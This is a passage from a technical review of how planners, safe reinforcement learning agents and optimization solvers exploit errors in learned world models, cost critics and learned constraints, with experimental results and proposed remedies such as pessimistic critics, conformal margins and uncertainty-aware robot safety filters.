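Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. This loss rate is a harsher measure than the success curve because it counts a problem as solved even if a plan worked by luck in only one round. With the cross-entropy method and DINO-WM on Wall, the final plan failed on 64 problems that some earlier plan had solved, while the number solved at any one time fell by only about 25 from its peak. The losses were not just noise around the goal, because the failing plan had a lower predicted cost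 than the working plan it replaced on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where the team could compare the two.

These results qualify an earlier view that only gradient planners have this weakness. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which proposes adversarially trained world models as a remedy, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that gradient planning on PointMaze lowered the predicted cost without lowering the true one, whereas the cross-entropy method showed practically no gap between the two. The table's results match theirs on PointMaze, but on Wall and Reacher the cross-entropy method failed on about half of the problems it had previously solved.

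Such losses are hard to see in most published tests because the agent can replan. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but replanning can't undo a collision. With replanning, the cross-entropy method solved 88% of the Wall problems by its second plan. The released settings for that test also stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse.

### Why the model does not recognize these plans

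One defense is to let the planner search freely and reject suspicious plans at the end. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans, using problems the planner had solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by the probability that a random failing plan scores as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. All of these use only the predicted outcome, which the planner's whole search works to make look like the goal. The goal is an ordinary scene, so the predicted end of a failing plan looks ordinary too. The predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the failing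 plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube.

The actions were slightly more informative. Scores based on unusually large actions reached 0.61 and 0.63 on Wall, but at most 0.56 on Cube. The team also tried clipping, which forces every sampled action into the range of the training data. This lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell slightly. In the adversarial Cube plans, each action is normal, but the model mispredicts the combination.

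### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result, and the round-trip check of Tian and colleagues compares the two. It uses a small inverse-dynamics network, trained on real transitions from the world model's training data, to estimate the action that leads from one state to the next. During planning, the network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes a plan whose actions differ from those estimates.

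Because the world model predicts only one state for every five actions, the check can't recover each action. Moving left and then right can end in the same place as moving right and then left. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average, while a network that estimated their sum was almost perfect. The check therefore compares sums. If s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block t, and g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) is the sum that the network reads from the predicted states before and after the block, the mismatch r(a) is the average of

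‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

over all blocks, and the planner minimizes ĉ(a) + λ·r(a) instead of ĉ(a). In each round, λ scales the mismatch so that its spread among the candidates stays in a fixed proportion to the spread of the predicted costs.

The check only has to change the ranking of the plans, which it does when the failing plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, exceeds its advantage in predicted cost. On Wall, with no labels corrected, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76 and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

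The check worked less well elsewhere. On Reacher, where actions don't simply add to the arm's position, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The check helped little when planners already had a low adversarial rate, and sometimes it seemed to hurt, as with JEPA-WM on PushT, where success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Longer search also reduced the benefit on Wall, where success with the check was 0.76 after 30 rounds but 0.65 after 60, still far above the 0.28 without it. This drop would be expected if the longer search had begun to find plans that satisfy both networks, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

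### When a longer search helps

Planners also fail because they haven't searched enough. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this cause from errors in the model's scoring by using tasks with a known solution. If the model gives the known solution a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the paper calls it a search failure. Otherwise the model scored some candidate at least as well as a plan that works, and the paper calls it a scoring failure.

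On PushT, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, none of the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM were. The cost formula was sound on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the outcomes the simulator reached, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance. When they applied it to the model's predictions, it scored 0.54.

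They then gave the planner four times as many candidates. On PushT, it solved 70 of 96 tasks with DINO-WM, up from 62, and 70 with JEPA-WM, up from 68. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but the number solved with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, a difference that could easily be chance.

Another experiment used the same PushT task and planner but made the model worse by storing its predictor at lower numerical precision. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. With JEPA-WM, they became the majority only below 5 bits. The balance between the two causes therefore depends on the model's errors as well as on the task.

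Their result on Wall seems to conflict with the decline that Tian and colleagues found there, because 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM were search failures. The settings differed, including plan length and the number of sequences kept in each round. Both findings can also be true of the same search. A failing plan can have a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced, but a higher one than a good path through the door that the planner never tried. A long enough search might then recover, but on Wall 60 rounds gave worse results than 30.

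### From distance to harm

The world models in these experiments score a plan by how far it ends from a goal, and a plan fails if it misses the goal. The results show that a planner can replace a working plan with a failing one that the model scores as better, but not how often this would happen with a predictor of harm. Tian and colleagues reasonably expect the same behavior wherever a planner optimizes against a learned model, but they tested only world models.

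The rate for harm predictors could be lower. Few action sequences move a cube to a chosen spot, but a robot usually has many harmless options, including standing still. Also, if the planner uses the harm predictor as a filter, it gains nothing by lowering the score of a plan that already passes. But harmful outcomes are rare in most records, so the predictor can have more blind spots, and pursuing reward may lead the planner into them.

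The reactor example comes closest to a safety problem, because the plan broke a limit that protected the equipment. The engineers knew that limit exactly, so no model had to learn it. The error was in the predicted pressure, and safety filters built on world models rely on the same kind of prediction.

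## Do safe reinforcement learning agents exploit their cost critics?

Safe reinforcement learning agents probably do exploit their cost critics, although the published measurements do not show how much. When researchers checked three algorithms against simulated episodes, the critics underestimated cost, and the agents often broke their safety limits during training. Some of the underestimation may instead occur because the critic lags behind a policy that keeps changing.

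Unlike the world models of the previous section, a cost critic estimates harm directly, and the search here is the training of the policy.

### The constrained decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and the next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

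J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)].

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. The agent has to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the safety limit. For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 for every second it spends within half a meter of a pedestrian. Ignoring the discount, a limit of 10 then allows ten such seconds per trip. The limit applies to the average trip, so single trips may exceed it.

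Many algorithms turn this into a problem without a hard limit, using the Lagrangian objective:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the policy's training objective. It works like the penalty weight that engineers set by hand, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training. If the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on reducing cost. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls and training puts relatively more weight on reward. Methods that alternate between changing the policy and changing λ are called primal-dual methods.

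The algorithm has to estimate the expected totals, so it trains two critics. The reward critic estimates the future reward of an action under the current policy, and the cost critic Q̂_C(s, a) estimates its future cost.

### One update, step by step

Consider a robot that can take three routes, with λ currently at 1. The algorithm scores each route by its reward minus its estimated cost. (The limit adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

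| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Score with the estimate | Score with the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | 5 | 8 | 8 | −3 | −3 |
| Arcade | 7 | 12 | 9 | −2 | −5 |
| Market | 7 | 12 | 15 | −8 | −5 |

The policy update favors the arcade, although the sidewalk is the best route and the only one within the limit of 10. Two separate pressures cause this mistake. The first is the optimizer's curse, which comes from minimizing a noisy cost estimate. The arcade and the market have the same reward and the same true cost, but the policy moves toward the arcade because the critic underestimates its cost by 3 and overestimates the market's by 3.

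The second pressure comes from the reward. The arcade's reward is 2 higher than the sidewalk's and its cost is 4 higher, so the policy would reject it if the critic were accurate. With the error, the arcade's estimated cost is only 1 higher. Accurate cost estimates make routes that trade more risk for more reward unattractive, so the ones that remain attractive tend to be those whose cost the critic underestimates. This would happen even if the policy lowered its estimated cost only as far as the limit requires.

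Next, the algorithm updates the multiplier. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1·(estimated cost − d)).

The policy now takes the arcade, which has a true cost of 12 and an estimated cost of 9. The multiplier should rise from 1 to 1.2, but it falls to 0.9. If nothing else changed, ten such updates would reduce it from 1 to 0, and the policy would then ignore cost. Ten correct updates would instead raise it to 3. The multiplier rises only when the estimate exceeds 10. If the critic still underestimates the cost by 3 at that point, the true cost is above 13, so the error effectively raises the limit from 10 to 13.

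An error of the same size for every action would do no damage in the reward critic, because the actions would keep their ranking, but the cost critic has to be accurate in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares its estimate with a fixed limit.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Most cost critics learn by temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate partly on later estimates. After each step, the algorithm moves Q̂_C(s, a) toward the target

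c(s, a) + γ·Q̂_C(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the policy would choose there. The first term is a real, observed cost. The second is the critic's own estimate for an action that the policy may favor precisely because the estimate is too low.

If the critic is 3 too low at the entrance to the arcade and γ is 0.99, the target for the step before is 2.97 too low. A hundred steps earlier, the inherited error is still about 1.1, so the robot also underestimates the cost of turning toward the arcade. New errors can add to the inherited one. If selection lowers the estimate by a further 0.03 at every step, then over a long sequence the total bias B satisfies B = −0.03 + 0.99·B, which gives B = −3, a hundred times the error added at each step.

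The problem should be worse for off-policy algorithms, which reuse experience from older policies. The current policy may prefer actions that the older policies rarely took, and the critic has little data on those actions. On-policy algorithms learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. However, off-policy algorithms need far fewer new episodes, which is an advantage when each episode can do harm.

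### What the measurements found

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) made the earlier measurement in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

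A year later, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reported the same bias in two other well-known methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each new policy close to the last one and solves an approximate version of the constrained problem at every step. PID Lagrangian sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is growing. Both methods consistently underestimated the true cost, measured over 1,000 episodes, across several environments.

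Both papers show the size of the bias only as training curves, so they are better evidence for its direction than for its size. The direction is unlikely to be due to sampling noise, because averaging over 100 episodes reduces the random variation of a single episode's cost by a factor of 10, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it by a factor of about 32.

The finding for CPO and PID Lagrangian is more surprising because both methods can measure their own violations more directly. In the formulas that Gao and colleagues give for them, the comparison with the limit starts from J_C(π), which an on-policy algorithm can average from its latest episodes. The critic only estimates how the next policy update will change that cost. Such an algorithm can measure a cost of 12 even if its critic estimates 9. But the critic still influences which actions the policy moves toward, so even as λ rises, the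 agent can keep choosing actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

On-policy learning did not solve the problem in Wu and colleagues' tests either. None of the five on-policy methods they used for comparison stayed within the limit on every task, even with 5 million training steps.

### Adding a margin where critics disagree

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, called CAL, is a form of pessimism. It trains several cost critics on the same data, with different initial weights, and replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

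bound = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation.

If four critics estimate the cost of the arcade at 7, 8, 10 and 11, their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is about 1.6. With k = 2, the bound is 12.2, so the multiplier rises as it should. With k = 0.5, the value the team used for most tasks, the bound is 9.8 and the multiplier still falls. If all four critics share a blind spot and estimate 9, the standard deviation is zero and the bound is 9 for any k.

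The margin also has a price. It rules out some policies that are in fact safe, and the team found that a large k held back the reward. CAL therefore adds a second part, local policy convexification, which changes the penalty as soon as the bound crosses the limit. The policy update uses

λ̃ = max(0, λ + κ·(bound − d))

in place of λ, where κ sets the strength of the reaction. With λ = 1, κ = 10 and a limit of 10, a bound of 10.5 raises the penalty to 6 at once, and a bound of 9.5 cuts it to 0. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The agent then collects more data on similar behavior, the critics come to agree, and the margin shrinks. Without this second part, performance oscillated severely, while too large a κ slowed the growth in reward.

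CAL reached rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and violations. With k set to 0, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Both tasks involve steering a simulated robot to the right button among obstacles. On one of them, the bound with k = 0.5 also did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Serious accidents are also typically rare, so the margin may be least reliable for them.

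The team also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where the policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. In the last two weeks of the four-week test, CAL had violation rates of 18.2% and 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. CAL clearly improved the trade-off between payments and violations, but its violation rate would still be unacceptable if each violation were an injury.

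### Remembering unsafe states

The method that Gao and colleagues propose, MICE, raises the estimated cost near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. It stores those unsafe states in a memory, in compressed form. For each new state, it finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes an extra cost:

extra cost = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)),

where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. A stored state at distance 0 contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09, and one at distance 1 contributes almost nothing. The critic's training target then includes the extra cost, multiplied by a weight β, on top of the real one.

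During training, MICE adjusts β by comparing the critic's estimates with the discounted cost of episodes from the current policy, the same kind of check that the researchers used to find the bias. It raises β when the estimates are too low and lowers β when they are too high.

In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the team reports no violations of the cost limit during training. On navigation tasks with hazards, MICE significantly reduced violations while earning similar or better rewards than the other methods. The critic's bias also approached zero. To test whether any extra caution would work as well, the team replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. So it matters where the extra cost is added, as one would expect if the harmful errors are concentrated in particular states.

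The memory covers only dangers the agent has met, so the robot would have to hit a glass door before MICE raised its cost estimate for glass doors. To stay relevant to the current policy, the memory holds unsafe states from the previous round of training, so a danger that the policy has long avoided may drop out. Searching the memory also takes more computing time as the memory grows.

The guarantees are weaker than the experiments. The proof that the critic converges to the right values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A second theorem limits how far one update can push the true cost over the limit. It allows an excess of

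√(2φ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

minus the total extra cost. Here φ is the largest permitted change to the policy, and ε is the largest expected difference in cost, in any state, between acting once by the new policy and acting by the old one. With the paper's settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess is about 1,400·ε. If ε were only 0.1, the theorem would permit an excess of 140 before the subtraction, when the limit in these experiments was 25.

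### Training the critic to overestimate

An earlier approach builds the caution into the critic's training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that receive only a yes-or-no signal of whether they have failed, for example whether a walking robot has fallen over. The critic estimates the probability of failure. Its training objective combines the usual temporal-difference error with a term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data.

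The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a simple table with one entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q̂_C(s, a) = target + α·(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is how often the policy takes the action, π_D(a|s) is how often the action occurs in the data, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the policy takes an action four times as often as the data do, the estimate rises by 3α. If the two frequencies are equal, the estimate doesn't change. The correction is therefore largest where the policy has moved furthest from the evidence, which is also where an exploited error is most likely to be. It can't distinguish a dangerous new action from a harmless one, so it discourages both.

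The agent also uses the critic to filter each action. It samples up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated failure probability, even if that estimate is above the threshold. This filter is itself a search, and the lowest of 100 estimates is likely to be too low. The overestimation in training has to be large enough to offset this error.

In five simulated tasks with robot arms, vehicles and a four-legged walker, the method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. CPO and an ensemble of critics also eventually reached almost no failures, but took longer. Lowering the permitted failure probability reduced failures further but made reward grow more slowly.

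Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to zero. They say this is because the critic is inaccurate early in training and because the method limits the probability of failure, not the number of failures. The failure rate dropped quickly over about 500 episodes. The filter's formula suggests a further difficulty, because its threshold is (1 − γ) times the permitted failure probability minus the failure rate in the previous round, which can never be positive when the permitted probability is zero. If the critic gives every action some chance of failure, the filter rejects all of them, and the agent always falls back on the action with the lowest of its 100 estimates.

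The team also points out that an agent with no prior data can't avoid failure completely, because it has to fail a few times to learn what failure is.

### When no new data arrive

An agent that learns online, by acting in its environment, collects the data that corrects its critic. If the critic underestimates the cost of the arcade, the policy goes there, the environment returns the true cost, and the critic trains on it. The agent has to commit a real violation for this to happen. The correction can also be slow when the agent stores a lot of experience. With a million stored steps and training batches of 256, a single collision appears in about one of every 3,900 batches on average.

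The advertising test falls between online and offline learning. The platform updated its policy only once a week, so any error the policy exploited could do damage for a full week before new data corrected it.

An offline agent trains on a fixed set of records and never acts during training. The policy can move toward an action whose cost the critic underestimates, and the critic can pass that error back to earlier decisions, with no new observations to correct either mistake. The company discovers the problem when it puts the robot on the street. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several offline methods on simulated running tasks with a speed limit. The table gives each policy's cost relative to the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. The number in parentheses is the reward, scaled so that 0 is the worst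 episode in the records and 1 is the best.

| Task | Plain imitation | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 (0.99) | 8.40 (0.99) | 0.00 (−1.01) | 0.00 (−1.01) | 0.89 (0.88) |
| Half-cheetah | 19.04 (0.98) | 63.94 (1.06) | 104.45 (0.95) | 14.70 (0.71) | 0.00 (0.86) |
| Hopper | 12.14 (0.76) | 14.92 (0.81) | 124.05 (0.26) | 0.00 (0.57) | 0.79 (0.68) |
| Walker | 5.38 (0.78) | 0.07 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.76) | 0.96 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.74) |

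Plain imitation copies the recorded behavior and uses no cost critic, yet it broke the limit on all four tasks, so much of the violation comes from the records. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline methods. BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than plain imitation on three of the four tasks, even though it was trained to satisfy the limit. This would happen if the policy had moved toward actions whose cost the critic underestimated, but a poorly tuned multiplier could have the same effect. On Hopper, BEAR-Lag went 124 times over the limit and earned only a third of the reward that imitation did, so it doesn't appear to have traded safety for reward. The training may have failed there.

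Strong pessimism can make an agent useless on one task and leave it unsafe on another. CPQ, which assigns high costs to unfamiliar or unsafe actions, incurred no cost on Ant but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. On Half-cheetah, it still exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin.

DRCORL, the method Guo and colleagues propose, stayed within the limit on all four tasks. It trains a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by removing noise in steps, to imitate the recorded behavior, then penalizes the policy for departing from that behavior. It also trains its cost critic to overestimate costs and checks an ensemble bound like the one in CAL against the limit. Because the method combines these precautions, the table can't show how much the conservative critic contributes.

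Guo and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the recorded behavior can't have a much higher cost than that behavior. This guarantee helps only if the recorded behavior is safe, and here imitation alone exceeded the cost limit by a factor of 4 to 19. They acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to achieve offline.

### Exploitation or lag?

A critic can underestimate cost even when the agent isn't exploiting it. It is supposed to estimate the cost of the current policy, but it has learned mostly from earlier ones. If the agent has just learned to run faster and now breaks the speed limit more often, the estimate will be too low until the critic has learned from the new behavior. A newly initialized network also tends to output values near zero, which is too low for any policy whose cost is well above zero.

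However, when a rising multiplier makes the policy safer, lag alone should cause the critic to overestimate the cost. Gao and colleagues describe the underestimation as consistent throughout training, which suggests that lag isn't the whole explanation. Reporting the bias separately for periods of rising and falling cost would be a more direct test, but they don't do this.

Training the critic more often should also reduce lag. Wu and colleagues tried this with three other off-policy methods, using up to 20 updates per environment step. The rewards improved, but the agents did not stay within their limits any better. This is some evidence against lag as the explanation. But in CAL every update changes the policy and the multiplier along with the critics. If the other methods work the same way, the policy also changed faster, so the extra updates may not have reduced the lag.

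The success of the remedies is weak evidence about the cause, because they raise the estimate whatever made it too low. Gao and colleagues tested a version of PID Lagrangian that trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. The bias shrank but did not disappear, which they attribute to the two networks changing slowly and staying correlated. Taking the higher of two estimates would also shrink a bias caused entirely by lag. For example, if lag lowers both critics' average estimate to 9, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages about 9.6.

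The CAL experiment with k = 0 is better evidence for a lasting error, because lag should fade as the policy stabilizes. The experiment removed the margin but kept the part of the method that stabilizes the policy, and on two tasks the agent still never settled within its cost limit. But both were button tasks, and costs were rare in at least one of them, so the critic may have been wrong because it had too little data, even without optimization selecting for its errors.

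A second critic could help separate exploitation from lag. It would train on the same data and schedule as the first, but the policy would never use its estimates. Both critics would lag equally, but only the first would be directly open to exploitation. Suppose the true cost is 12, the first critic estimates 9, and the second estimates 11. Exploitation of the first critic's own errors would then account for about 2 of the 3 units by which it underestimates the cost. The remaining unit would come from lag or from an error that both critics share. Since the policy can exploit shared errors too, the 2 units would be a minimum. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report such a comparison.

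## Does a learned safety limit hold when an optimizer pushes against it?

An uncorrected learned limit often fails when an optimizer pushes against it. On two test problems, a limit with a calibrated margin held at the intended rate against a solver, but the proof behind the margin relies on an assumption that rules out these failures. Learned safety filters for robots prevent many failures, but they also block some safe actions. Three recent studies of these filters did not test them against a planner that searches for plans the filter will allow.

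In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit applies to the average cost over many trips. Here the predictor passes or refuses each decision.

### Why solvers end up at the limit

Companies use optimization software to choose prices, recipes and equipment settings that minimize cost within fixed limits. When nobody can write a limit as a formula, they can fit a model to past data and give the solver the model instead, an approach called constraint learning. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, mention an earlier project that used a learned toxicity function to constrain chemotherapy for stomach cancer. In a simple form, the solver has to

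minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and ĥ(x) ≥ b,

where x is the decision, f its cost, g the known limits, ĥ the learned prediction and b the required value.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a simulated reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen. The solver chose two gas flows, the temperature and the reactor's length and diameter to minimize cost while keeping the benzene flow at 50 or more.

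Cheaper designs tend to produce less benzene, so the solver lowers the cost until the predicted flow is exactly 50, the minimum allowed. If the model overestimates the flow by 1, a design with a predicted flow of 60 still meets the limit, but one with a predicted flow of 50 does not. If errors at the limit were equally likely in both directions and didn't affect the solver's choice, about half the solutions would violate the limit.

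But the predictor's errors affect which designs the solver chooses. Like a policy trained against a cost critic, the solver favors low-cost designs that pass only because of an error, so more than half of the designs it chooses could break the limit.

Ovalle and colleagues trained four types of model on 1,000 noisy samples from the simulator and solved 100 versions of the problem with different random costs. They wanted at least 90% of the solutions to meet the true limit, but no single uncorrected model achieved this. At most a fifth of the random designs reached a flow of 50, so the models had relatively little data in the region where the solver was working.

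### A margin from held-out errors

The correction uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's errors on held-out data into a range around each new prediction. Ovalle and colleagues trained the flow model ĥ on 800 designs and a second model û to estimate the size of its error. For each of the other 200 designs, they divided the actual error by û. The 181st smallest of these ratios, q, is the cutoff for a 90% target. The solver then has to satisfy

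ĥ(x) − q·û(x) ≥ 50.

If q is 2 and û(x) is 1.5, the predicted flow must be at least 53. The margin grows where the second model predicts larger errors.

With this conformal margin, at least 90% of the solutions met the true limit for all four model types. An ensemble method, which trains up to 50 models and requires 90% of them to predict that a solution meets the limit, came close to that rate only with neural networks and took about a hundred times as long to solve. The conformal designs cost about 7% more than the ensemble's. The conformal method also met a 95% target.

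In a second problem, the solver had to find the cheapest food basket from 25 commodities that was palatable and met 12 nutritional requirements. Only the conformal method reached the 90% target, at a cost difference of about 1%. Its classifier was slightly less accurate than the single uncorrected one (83.3% against 84.3%) because it had set aside 200 training examples for calibration, so the margin mattered more than average accuracy. However, another neural network supplied the "true" palatability in this test, so the result doesn't show how often people would accept the baskets.

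### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the range for a new design drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. The solver's design is not a random draw, so Ovalle and colleagues add an assumption. Whether a design passes the corrected constraint must be independent of whether its range contains the true flow, both among designs that truly meet the limit and among those that break it. They concede that this could fail if the passing designs lie mostly where the ranges are unreliable, but they consider an assumption of this kind unavoidable.

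The assumption can hold for designs that break the limit only if none of them pass. A design passes when its whole range is at or above 50, so the range is wrong for every passing design whose true flow is below 50. Yet the assumption requires the range to be right at least 90% of the time for these designs. The theorem's conclusion is that at most 10% of passing designs break the limit, but its assumption already implies that none do.

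Without the assumption, calibrating separately on bad designs shows only that at most 10% of random bad designs pass. If 85% of random designs are bad, up to 8.5% of all designs could be bad and still pass. Even if every good design also passes, up to 36% of the passing designs could then be bad. The solver picks the cheapest passing design, which could be bad even more often.

The results were much better than this worst case, presumably because most bad designs fall too far short of 50 to come close to passing. They are good evidence about these two problems because the solver optimized against the corrected limit. But all 100 versions of each problem reused the same data and calibration set, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new samples. The margin also can't protect against a blind spot, such as the closed glass door, if the calibration data contain no examples of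 it.

### Keeping decisions near the data

Another remedy restricts the solver to decisions that resemble past ones. Zhu and Burer call the permitted region a validity domain. The simplest validity domain is a box that keeps each variable between its lowest and highest recorded values. The convex hull of the recorded decisions is tighter because it permits only their weighted averages.

The extended hull also includes the recorded outcomes, and usually leaves out samples that broke the limit. A decision and its predicted outcome must together be a weighted average of recorded decisions and their outcomes. This can exclude a prediction that doesn't fit the data even when the decision looks ordinary.

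Zhu and Burer tested the three domains on two kinds of problems with known answers. In one, the solver had to stay inside a ball in 5 or 10 dimensions. In the other, it set the prices of two products without letting demand exceed a cap. The table gives median errors relative to the box, whose error is set to 1.

| Problem | Domain | Amount by which the solution broke the limit | Error in the optimal value |
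|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 5 dimensions | Convex hull | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Ball, 5 dimensions | Extended hull | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| Ball, 10 dimensions | Convex hull | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Ball, 10 dimensions | Extended hull | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| Pricing | Convex hull | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Pricing | Extended hull | 0.11 | 10.82 |

The ordinary hull barely helped with pricing, where 1,000 samples already filled most of the box. The extended hull reduced violations by 89%, but its optimal value was much further from the true one. Zhu and Burer accept this trade-off because a solution that breaks the limit can't be optimal.

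The ball is a favorable case, as the paper acknowledges, because any average of points inside a ball is also inside it. Safe robot routes don't have this property. If some past drives passed a pillar on the left and others passed it on the right, their average runs into the pillar.

A local measure of similarity avoids this mistake. *Overcoming the Optimizer's Curse* (Tsiourvas and Perakis, 2024) uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbors. A value near 1 means the point is typical. The factor is too complicated to give a solver directly, so the method searches the decision space piece by piece. A network built from the usual simple neurons divides that space into regions, and its output is linear within each one.

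Their method keeps only regions that contain a typical data point. Within each region it requires the solution to lie close to such a point x′, at a distance of at most

t·max{δ(x′, x″), d(x″)},

where x″ is the nearest neighbor of x′, δ is the distance between two points, d(x″) is the distance from x″ to its own nearest neighbor, and t is a threshold near 1. With t = 1, a bound on the best value in each region let them skip between 87.5% and 99.9% of the search space, depending on the network.

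These rules restrict the decision during the search, unlike the novelty scores that failed on optimized robot plans. They can't correct errors close to the data, such as those from wrong labels. They also depend on a sensible measure of distance. For example, a route through a closed glass door is far from every past drive if the measure accounts for the door, but not if it compares only depth images in which the door looks like an opening.

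### Robot filters that check an imagined outcome

A latent safety filter applies a learned limit to a robot that acts from camera images. Its world model encodes each image as a latent state z and predicts the next state z′ after an action a. A learned margin ℓ(z) is negative if the state is a failure, such as a toppled block. The filter also needs to know whether a failure is still avoidable, so it learns a value function that approximately satisfies

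V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}.

V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V of the predicted next state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action its task policy proposed. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest predicted safety.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a learned safety limit can fail outside the training data. The world model was trained on few examples of a simulated car entering one of two forbidden zones. When it predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so the value function learned to rate the drive as safe.

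UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold using only familiar data, because nobody has labeled examples of dangers the robot has never encountered. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar behavior but not missed dangers. In a test where the car had never encountered a failure, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

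In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues compared the filters over 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is the same kind of filter without the uncertainty check. The filter in the last row uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which doesn't distinguish ignorance from ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded safely | Actions overridden |
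|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder measure | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

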